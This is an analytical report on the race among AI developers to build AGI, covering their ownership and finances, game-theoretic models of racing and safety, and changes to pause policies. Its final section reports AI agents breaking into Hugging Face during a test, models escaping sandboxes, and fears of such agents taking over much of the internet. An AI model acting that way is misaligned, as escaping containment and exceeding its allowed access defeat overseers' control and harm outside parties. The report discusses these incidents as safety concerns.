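# The race among AI developers to build AGI, and whether removing a competitor would concentrate power

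## The leading developers, and what leadership, removal and concentration mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. There is no agreed test for it, and developers define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for instance, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

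The race to build AGI is between a handful of frontier developers, meaning companies whose best model is at or near the highest capability available. The American-owned ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. They spend most of their money on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run their models.

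People who worry about the race to build AGI tend to fear that competition will make developers rush and become careless, and that one of them will win. If one company dropped out, that could easily ease one of these worries while making the other worse.

### How the rivalry began

The fear that a single developer would win the race to AGI is older than most of the companies in it. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. In spring 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, the two of them and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made public both that email and one from 2017, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that OpenAI was founded partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship, and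 objected that the control Musk wanted could make him the dictator. Because these messages were private, they are better evidence of motive than a press release, though the founders surely had other motives too.

Anthropic came out of OpenAI in much the same way. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the researchers who left in 2021 to found it feared that OpenAI, under Altman, was not on a path to develop AI safely. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board years earlier, started xAI in 2023. Each new company was supposed to be an alternative to whoever was ahead, and each added a competitor to the race.

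### Who owns and pays for them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Its holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%. These figures probably predate the 2026 fundraising and so overstate both stakes. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had 13% by October, according to CNA's *SoftBank completes final phase of $30 billion investment in OpenAI*. OpenAI's money comes mostly from outside investors. In March 2026 they committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Amazon owes $35 billion of its share only if OpenAI lists on a stock exchange or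 reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 but did not sell control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders vote together through one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, with places for five independent trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the board. The founders own only about 10% of the company. Amazon owns 14.7% and Google 13.7%, both in non-voting shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

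Google DeepMind has simpler finances. It is a division of Alphabet, Google's listed parent, which funds it from the profits of its other businesses. Meta, the owner of Facebook, also funds its own models, and Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes. xAI, which makes Grok, merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026, and SpaceX went public in June.

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi are listed companies that fund their models from their other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot is a venture-backed start-up. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) mentions that DeepSeek was close to raising $12 billion by October. Several of these companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

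The developers on this list are less separate than they look. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and sells it computing capacity. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, interprets such stakes as hedges by large technology companies that are unsure of their own models.

### The field in December 2026

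Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, and seven technology companies invested another $26 billion through a private sale. Press valuations of the company range from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, mostly because they use share prices from different times. The lower figure is based on the offer price and the higher on the opening price of $111.50. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* values the company at nearly $1.8 trillion, based on the closing price of $97.17.

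Whether Anthropic's listing was the largest ever depends on whether one counts the extra shares that SpaceX's underwriters took up. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX first raised but less than the $85.7 billion it had raised once those shares were included. Anthropic's total would rise to $93.5 billion if its own underwriters did the same, as Moran (2026) points out in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

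The listing required Anthropic to publish its accounts. OpenAI, still private, gave its investors figures that reached the press. The table compares the two companies' figures for the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) provides the figures for Anthropic, and *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* (Jin) provides those for OpenAI.

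| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | about 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the size of the $7 billion revenue gap is uncertain, though its direction is clear. The companies' growth rates matter as much as the gap. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply from about 144% in the second quarter, just as OpenAI's picked up.

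Two weeks after the listing, Pejic (2026) argued in Fortune, in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, that only Anthropic and Google were now serious contenders. Pejic, who writes about technology and finance from outside the industry, reasoned that better models require more money, which Anthropic can now raise from the public and Google already has. Anthropic's shares had performed well but not spectacularly, which set a sober benchmark for the next company to list. He expected that OpenAI, with lower revenue and far larger losses, would have to list below its last private valuation of $1.25 trillion, raise comparatively little and fall behind.

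Most of his figures are accurate. The revenues match Anthropic's filing and press reports on OpenAI, and his $107 billion for Anthropic's fundraising is right if the private sale counts. He says OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, but $10.9 billion is about 19 times $567 million. The two losses also don't seem comparable. OpenAI's is exactly 109% of its revenue, so it looks like an adjusted figure, whereas Anthropic's is unadjusted. Without share-based pay and some charitable charges, Anthropic made a profit of roughly $2.5 billion, so the contrast on a comparable basis is greater than he suggests. His figure of 55% for Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

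Pejic's conclusion that OpenAI has left the race is weaker than his figures. Investors had put $11 billion into OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation less than two weeks before Anthropic listed, although OpenAI had first hoped for a larger round at a higher price. Its revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. One of the two companies he says remain in the race also owns nearly a seventh of the other. Pejic reasonably forecasts that OpenAI will have more trouble raising money than its rivals, but he has not shown that it has left the race, and its models suggest that it is still competing.

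### Three meanings of leadership

In this debate, "leader" can mean the company with the best model, the most revenue or the most compute. People switch between these meanings, and at the end of 2026 no single company leads on all three.

Leadership can mean having the best model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, combines results on office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, the highest of the models listed as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. By this measure, if the race had two leaders, they would be Anthropic and OpenAI.

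Users ranked the models differently. On the website Arena, people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and their votes produce a rating similar to those used in chess. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家, showed Gemini models in the top three places for the week of 23 to 29 November, led by Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527. A Meta model tied for third on points, Anthropic's best model scored 1507, and OpenAI had none in the top ten. Yet Anthropic held the first three places in the separate ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Among the rest, OpenAI was ahead of all but a few Google models. The index and Arena differ partly because several of these models came out after October, but more because the index checks whether a model completed a task, while Arena's votes record which answer people preferred.

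The first kind of test seems more relevant to a race to AGI, but neither kind measures the lead, which is how far ahead in time one developer is of the next most capable one. The lead matters most in the arguments about racing. Points on an index do not convert into weeks or months, and the top place changes hands often.

Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on revenue, subject to the caveat about accounting. Alphabet is a far bigger business than either, but Google is hard to rank because much of its AI income, as Pejic notes, is included in subscriptions to its office software and cloud services and is not reported as model sales.

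Compute is the least clear of the three, because developers do not publish how many chips they have running. Anthropic's filing lists $895.4 billion in spending commitments, most of them for compute, but these are future bills. According to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September and roughly half the total by the end of 2030, and Anthropic warned that its partners might fail to find the money for the chips. In the third quarter the company ran short of capacity and bought more on short contracts at a much higher price, which is the main reason it slipped into an operating loss. Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres and has enough capacity left over to rent some to Anthropic. It probably has more compute than Anthropic or OpenAI, but that is an inference from who sells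 compute to whom.

The company with the most revenue rents part of its computing from a competitor. Users prefer the competitor's models for general conversation, though the competitor trails by eight points on the index. A claim that "the leader would pull away" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the lead is in capability, sales or chips.

### Removal and weakening

Removal means the loss of a developer as an independent competitor at the frontier. It can happen through failure, acquisition, exclusion by a government or supplier, or withdrawal, when a company stops trying to build the most capable models. Weakening is a loss of money, compute, staff, customers or speed that leaves a developer in the race but further behind. Pejic predicts weakening for OpenAI, at least at first.

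The word "independent" is important in that definition. When xAI merged with SpaceX, it ceased to be a separate company, but the number of competitors stayed the same because SpaceX had no frontier models of its own. If Google bought the rest of Anthropic, the number would fall by one, even if every researcher kept working and Claude stayed on sale. Google's present stake falls well short of that because it carries no votes. Independence is still a matter of degree, since the stake gives Google a financial interest in its rival's success.

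Removing a developer from the race doesn't have to destroy its resources. If a developer fails and its staff, chips and trained models go to the company already in the lead, that company will move faster and have one fewer competitor.

### Two kinds of concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms account for a market's sales. Concentration of power is a broader concept, the ability of a few people or organisations to impose outcomes on others without effective checks. Market concentration often leads to concentration of power, because a company with most of the customers has more money and is harder to do without, but one can exist without the other.

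Suppose that a developer trained a model able to break the encryption that protects banks and ministries, and kept it for internal use. Market shares would not change, so an official who looked only at sales would miss that a few people inside one company could now read other people's secrets and move their money. The case is hypothetical but not far-fetched. Pejic attributes the rise in Anthropic's shares at the start of December partly to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards.

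Their own company's rules, such as the power of Anthropic's trust to replace most of the board, would partly restrain those few people. So would governments, and so would other developers with models nearly as good, who could find the same weakness, help to repair it or offer the victims a defence. Removing a competitor takes away the restraint that other developers provide, a loss that market shares don't measure.

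If OpenAI, for example, left the frontier next year, its exit could have three effects. The race might slow because each remaining company would have one fewer rival to fear. The market might become more concentrated as OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic, Google or a cheaper Chinese model. The leader might also escape checks that OpenAI's presence had imposed on it.

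## Why developers race even when they fear the result

Whether the race would slow if OpenAI left depends on why the others are racing. A company that thought AGI was safe would have an obvious reason to hurry. It is harder to explain why a company would hurry if its leaders believed AGI might kill everyone, including themselves. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of that case. They are too simple to forecast anything, but they show what a developer would have to believe for racing to make sense.

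### Cutting safety to finish first

Much of the later work builds on a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance that its AI causes a disaster that ruins every team.

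A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that an enmity of 0.4 means losing is 40% as bad as a disaster. A team can have some enmity without hating its rivals, for example if it owes investors a great deal of money.

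Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.9, Team B has 0.6, both teams know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If A took every precaution, B could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. B would then have nearly a 70% chance of a success worth 1, which is better than the 0.5 it gets if A succeeds. B would therefore try to overtake A, so A would have to cut its precautions until B no longer wanted to.

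That happens when A's safety has fallen to 0.6. To win, B would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, which gives it an expected value of 0.3. If B lets A win instead, it has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also 0.3. B has nothing to gain by cutting safety further, so A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when capabilities are public, the winner's safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity (here 0.3 ÷ 0.5), up to a maximum of 1.

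The danger in this race comes from A cutting safety to stay ahead of B. B's own recklessness harms no one because B never wins. If A's lead were only 0.1, its safety would fall to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. At its current lead, A could take every precaution and still stay ahead if enmity were 0.3 or less.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about one another makes the teams less safe. For two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities could each be anything from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and an average of 67% if everybody knows everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind gives up nearly all its precautions. Adding teams usually increases the risk too.

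Enmity is the part of the model that people can most easily change. Bova and colleagues study a pledge in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms in the example pledged half the prize, and thought the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31. A's safety would rise from 0.6 to 0.96, because losing would be less bad for its rivals and A would have less to fear from them. This assumes that the winner would keep its pledge, which is hard to count on once it has become extraordinarily powerful.

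### What a developer demands for a month's delay

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once and then finds out who won. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead holds safety effort fixed and lets each developer choose its speed, meaning the share of its compute it spends on making models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe could happen at any point in this period, and it would destroy every developer's business, whoever caused it.

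Going slower has two effects on the danger. Safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but people also spend longer living with each dangerous model. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month". He measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. A value of 8% a month means that another month takes 0.08 off that total. (A total of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe.)

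A developer in the race accepts another month's delay only if the value of the month is at least

Nr + κ(N−1)π.

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of developers, which Gan sets at three.
- r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later. He assumes 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.
- κ (kappa) is how strongly an early arrival improves the chance of winning. At his value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
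- π is the share of the industry's final value that goes only to the winner, which he assumes is half. The rest is the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or not.

The formula compares what a developer gains by reaching AGI a month earlier with what it risks. With three equal developers, each has a one-in-three chance of the prize, and reaching AGI a month before the others adds about 1.7 percentage points to that chance. The prize is worth one and a half times each developer's stake, meaning what it expects to have at the end, so the better odds are worth 2.5% of that stake. Receiving the payoff a month sooner is worth another 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%.

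But the extra speed also makes a catastrophe more likely, and the loss would fall equally on all three developers. A developer that speeds up counts only its own third of that loss. A month of delay therefore has to be worth three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, before a developer will accept it. Gan rounds this to 8.3%.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Per cent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | r | 0.25 |
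| Hazard externality | (N−1)r | 0.50 |
| Contest incentive | κ(N−1)π | 7.5 |
| Total for a racing developer | Nr + κ(N−1)π | 8.25 |
| Total under a common rule | r | 0.25 |

The hazard externality is the part of the risk that a developer ignores because it falls on others. The contest incentive is the gain from arriving before rivals, rather than just arriving early. A common rule that sets one speed for all developers removes both. No developer can get ahead of the others, and together they weigh the whole danger to their joint business, so they accept a delay for 1/33 of the safety benefit that a racing developer would require.

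In Gan's scenario, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one developer adopted the slower speed, the chance would fall only to 57%, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way. Even a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would be disappointed by how little it reduced the risk by slowing down alone.

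Gan describes these numbers as scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on research, and then chooses κ so that the model produces that result. The 7.5% attributed to the contest is therefore what remains after discounting and the hazard externality explain 0.75%. It would also include any hurry that comes from developers underestimating the danger or from their engineers enjoying the work.

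The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and the contest supplies only about one percentage point of that. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, compared with a common rule, also falls. It drops from 91% to 69% if he removes the contest first, and from 39% to 20% if he removes the hazard externality first. Averaged over both orders, it falls from 65% to 44%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the harm will take three times as much risk for the same prize.

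In the model, if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and indifference to others' losses would make developers go at least as fast as assumed, even without competition. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, although he thinks the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate. Anyone who accepts the researchers' figure should be cautious about blaming the race on the desire to be first.

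### Racing at an expected loss

Developers in Gan's model slow down if the safety benefit is large enough, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), they keep racing however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose two players are racing to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy takes a prize worth 100. Deploying costs 10. The AGI has an 80% chance of working as intended and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, in which each player would lose 1,000. The first player to deploy can expect 80 from the prize, minus 200 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, for a total of −130. The player that waits gets none of the prize and still faces the disaster, so it can expect −200, which is 70 worse than deploying first.

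If the disaster cost 10,000 instead, the two figures would be −1,930 and −2,000, and deploying first would still be better by 70. Both players face the same expected cost of disaster, so it cancels out of the comparison. Waiting does not protect a developer from disaster in Tan's race. But in a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire may avoid the war altogether, so a more destructive war is a better reason not to start one.

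With these numbers, the players race for any prize above 12.5, which is the cost of deploying divided by the chance of success. Deployment has a positive expected value only for prizes above 262.5, because the prize must also outweigh the risk of disaster. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". A worse disaster raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows.

Fear can even speed the players up. Suppose one of them believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of working and its rival's only 70%. The expected loss from letting the rival go first is now 300, and the advantage of deploying first rises from 70 to 170. Tan calls the extra 100 the "saviour premium", which grows with the size of the disaster. A company founded to be safer than whoever was ahead, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were, could easily reason this way.

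Sharing the prize would prevent a race better than fear would. In Tan's formula, the prize needed to start a race grows without limit as the loser's share approaches half.

The model's weakness is that it leaves out the outcome in which neither player deploys. Both would then get zero, which is much better than −130. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the other player will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. He defends the assumption as a description of a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That is reasonable if nobody can influence the rival, but the model assumes this about real developers and so can't test whether it is true.

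### When rivals can react

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption and let two firms change speed at any moment in response to each other. A safety threshold, which represents how capable a system people can currently manage, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay below it. Once the more advanced firm passes it, both face a risk of disaster that stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above it.

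Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. At levels of danger in between, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The boundaries depend on how much profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If both firms slow down, each gives up growth of (1−g)(α−β), because each also avoids some harm from the other's progress. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1−g)α. Restraint is possible once the hazard, suitably averaged over a race, exceeds the first amount, but racing breaks down only when the hazard exceeds the second.

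In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they both kept pace with the safety threshold. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it makes slowing down the worse choice against a rival that won't do the same.

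Whether firms race also depends on how far capability is ahead of safety. In the cooperative equilibrium, two equally advanced firms race until they reach the safety threshold, then advance only as fast as it does. If they are already somewhat above it, they stop and wait for safety to catch up, but if they are far above it, they race. Their existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so if the gap is large enough, waiting isn't worth the prolonged risk and lost growth. Two firms that would pause this year might therefore refuse to pause later, when the danger was greater.

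A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up even in the cooperative equilibrium, so a leader that pauses has to accept losing its lead. There is some evidence that people behave this way too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a two-player race. They reacted mainly to their position, rather than to the risk or their own taste for risk, and tended to choose unsafe development when they fell behind. This was only a game, though, and the players' lives were not at stake.

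Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of knowing a rival's progress. Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and the longer that delay, the further a cheat can get before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. The two papers differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use a rival's position only to judge how many precautions they can take and still win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms interact repeatedly, so they can use the same knowledge to check that a rival has slowed down and to retaliate if it hasn't.

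### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People who think the race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes this view but illustrates it with a set of payoffs. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A side that races therefore gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races, so both race and each gets 2.

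The obvious objection is that nobody gains by winning a race that kills them. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, sets this out in a simple model. If one side's AI works, that side wins, and the other loses as much as the winner gains. If the AI escapes control, everybody dies. The model uses illustrative values of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for extinction, and gives each side an even chance of winning if both build.

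| Expected value to one side | 5% risk of extinction | 20% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side builds | 5 | −10 |
| Both sides build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

At a 5% risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If one side holds back, the other gets 5 by building and nothing by waiting. At a 20% risk, building alone is worth −10, so neither side wants to build if it expects the other to hold back. The game is then a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, so each will wait for the stag if the other does.

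If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a developer whose rival doesn't build stops gaining from building once the risk of extinction reaches 10%. At a risk of 100%, building gains nothing even if the rival builds, because everyone dies either way.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a similar conclusion about the United States and China, and call the situation a trust dilemma. According to Tan's summary, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Otherwise, developers face a prisoner's dilemma.

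Tan replies that these authors describe the moment before a race begins. Once the rival is building, only the last two rows of the table matter, and in those rows building is better than stopping at either level of risk (−4.5 against −14, and −18 against −26). The essay's own numbers therefore support Tan if the rival is certain to go ahead. Calling the game a stag hunt shows that both sides could stop together, but not that one of them should stop first.

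So the dispute is partly about how likely the rival is to stop. With the payoffs in the table, a developer that sees a 20% risk of extinction does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 44%. The required chance is about 81% at a 12% risk and 11% at a 50% risk. The more dangerous a developer thinks AGI is, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. Tan's players can't weigh the danger against the chance that the rival will stop, because the model sets that chance at zero.

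The incentive to race also depends on how much a developer wants to win compared with how much it fears extinction. If winning were as good as extinction is bad, the race would remain a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 50%. One reader of the essay pointed out that somebody in charge might personally accept a considerable risk if they expected AGI to save them from dying of old age. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

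Losing is probably less frightening for a company than for a country. Governments may fear that AGI would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to overcome all opposition. A company that loses to another company mostly loses money and prestige. If losing carried no penalty in the example, a 29% chance that the rival would stop, instead of 44%, would be enough at a 20% risk. But the people who decide whether to race are the ones with the most to gain from winning. An essay in Time observes that most people may not care much whether Meta beats Microsoft, but investors and researchers who want fame and fortune might care a lot.

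Developers also disagree about what their own participation does to the risk. The table assumes that AGI is equally dangerous whether one side builds it or both do. If joining the race raised the risk of extinction from 20% to 40%, the expected value of joining would be −36, worse than the −26 from letting the rival win. A developer that believed this should stop even if its rivals continued. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to think that racing adds to the danger. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next.

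Oddly, their own payoffs don't go that far. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for the danger, but a side that holds back alone still gets 0, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. They admit they are unsure what a side should do if its rival were certain to race. Their case against racing depends more on the claim that no side faces such a rival, because each side's conduct affects the other's.

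In Gan's scenario, a single company's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which gives some support to the idea that one developer's choice matters. A company that fears catastrophe but considers itself the most careful developer would instead expect the risk to rise if it left the race to the others.

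## How rivalry has affected what developers do

If these models describe real companies, we should expect a developer to take fewer precautions when its rivals are close and to be reluctant to slow down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on how far ahead it was, which is roughly what the models predict. But later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

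### Anthropic's promise to pause

Since 2023, Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules it must follow before it trains or releases more dangerous models. The original version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That requirement applied regardless of what other companies did.

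Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes the company's promise to hold back depend on its competitors. Anthropic will hold back if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, such as one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will do so until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to hold back if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level are safe and it can't yet match their safety.

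Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic also has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it can carry on when it is uncertain. OpenAI's best model was barely behind Anthropic's in October, so Anthropic would have struggled to claim a significant lead, at least among released models. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July, still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

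The rule is close to Armstrong's model, in which the leader gives up precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's explanation also resembles the theory. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so if a careful one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because it expected reckless competitors, not because one had overtaken it.

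Anthropic also gave a reason other than rivalry for changing its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy discouraged the company from admitting that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company without competitors could have the same problem, but it would be less severe because a pause would do much less damage if nobody could overtake the company.

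People disagree about how much the revision changed. An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for it points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the same post replied that the old text was clearly unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. The employee admits that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

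The revision is the clearest evidence that competition has changed a developer's safety policy, because Anthropic itself names competition as the main reason for it. But the revision changed only what Anthropic promised, and a company can be more careful than it promised to be.

### The pauses of the summer and autumn

When Anthropic revised the policy, it was holding back Mythos, then its most capable model, from general release. It did so from February to June. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

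OpenAI's pauses came after its own models misbehaved. That summer, a large group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, during an unrelated test. In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI paused again in September, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters reported that month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model.

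OpenAI's slowdown doesn't seem to have caused its rivals to slow down. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but its own models had also broken out of tests. The two companies probably slowed at about the same time because they had similar accidents. Both companies kept selling their models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

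OpenAI maintains that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises an essay in which the company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. If that is accurate, the pause fits Gan's model, in which enough danger makes a developer slow down, better than Tan's, in which danger never does. When an AI has just escaped from a test, there is good reason to think a month of safety work would be worth more than usual.

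How much a developer loses by pausing is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company that short of compute can serve customers with the chips a pause frees, so it may lose less by pausing than a company with chips to spare.

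### The calls to slow down together

By September, people inside the companies were asking for a general slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees of AI developers called for international control over when anyone builds AI above a given level of capability. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic because he was concerned that AI companies were putting competition ahead of safety. On 11 September the press reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement could be difficult.

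The next day, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. He said AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that a more capable version of the group that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

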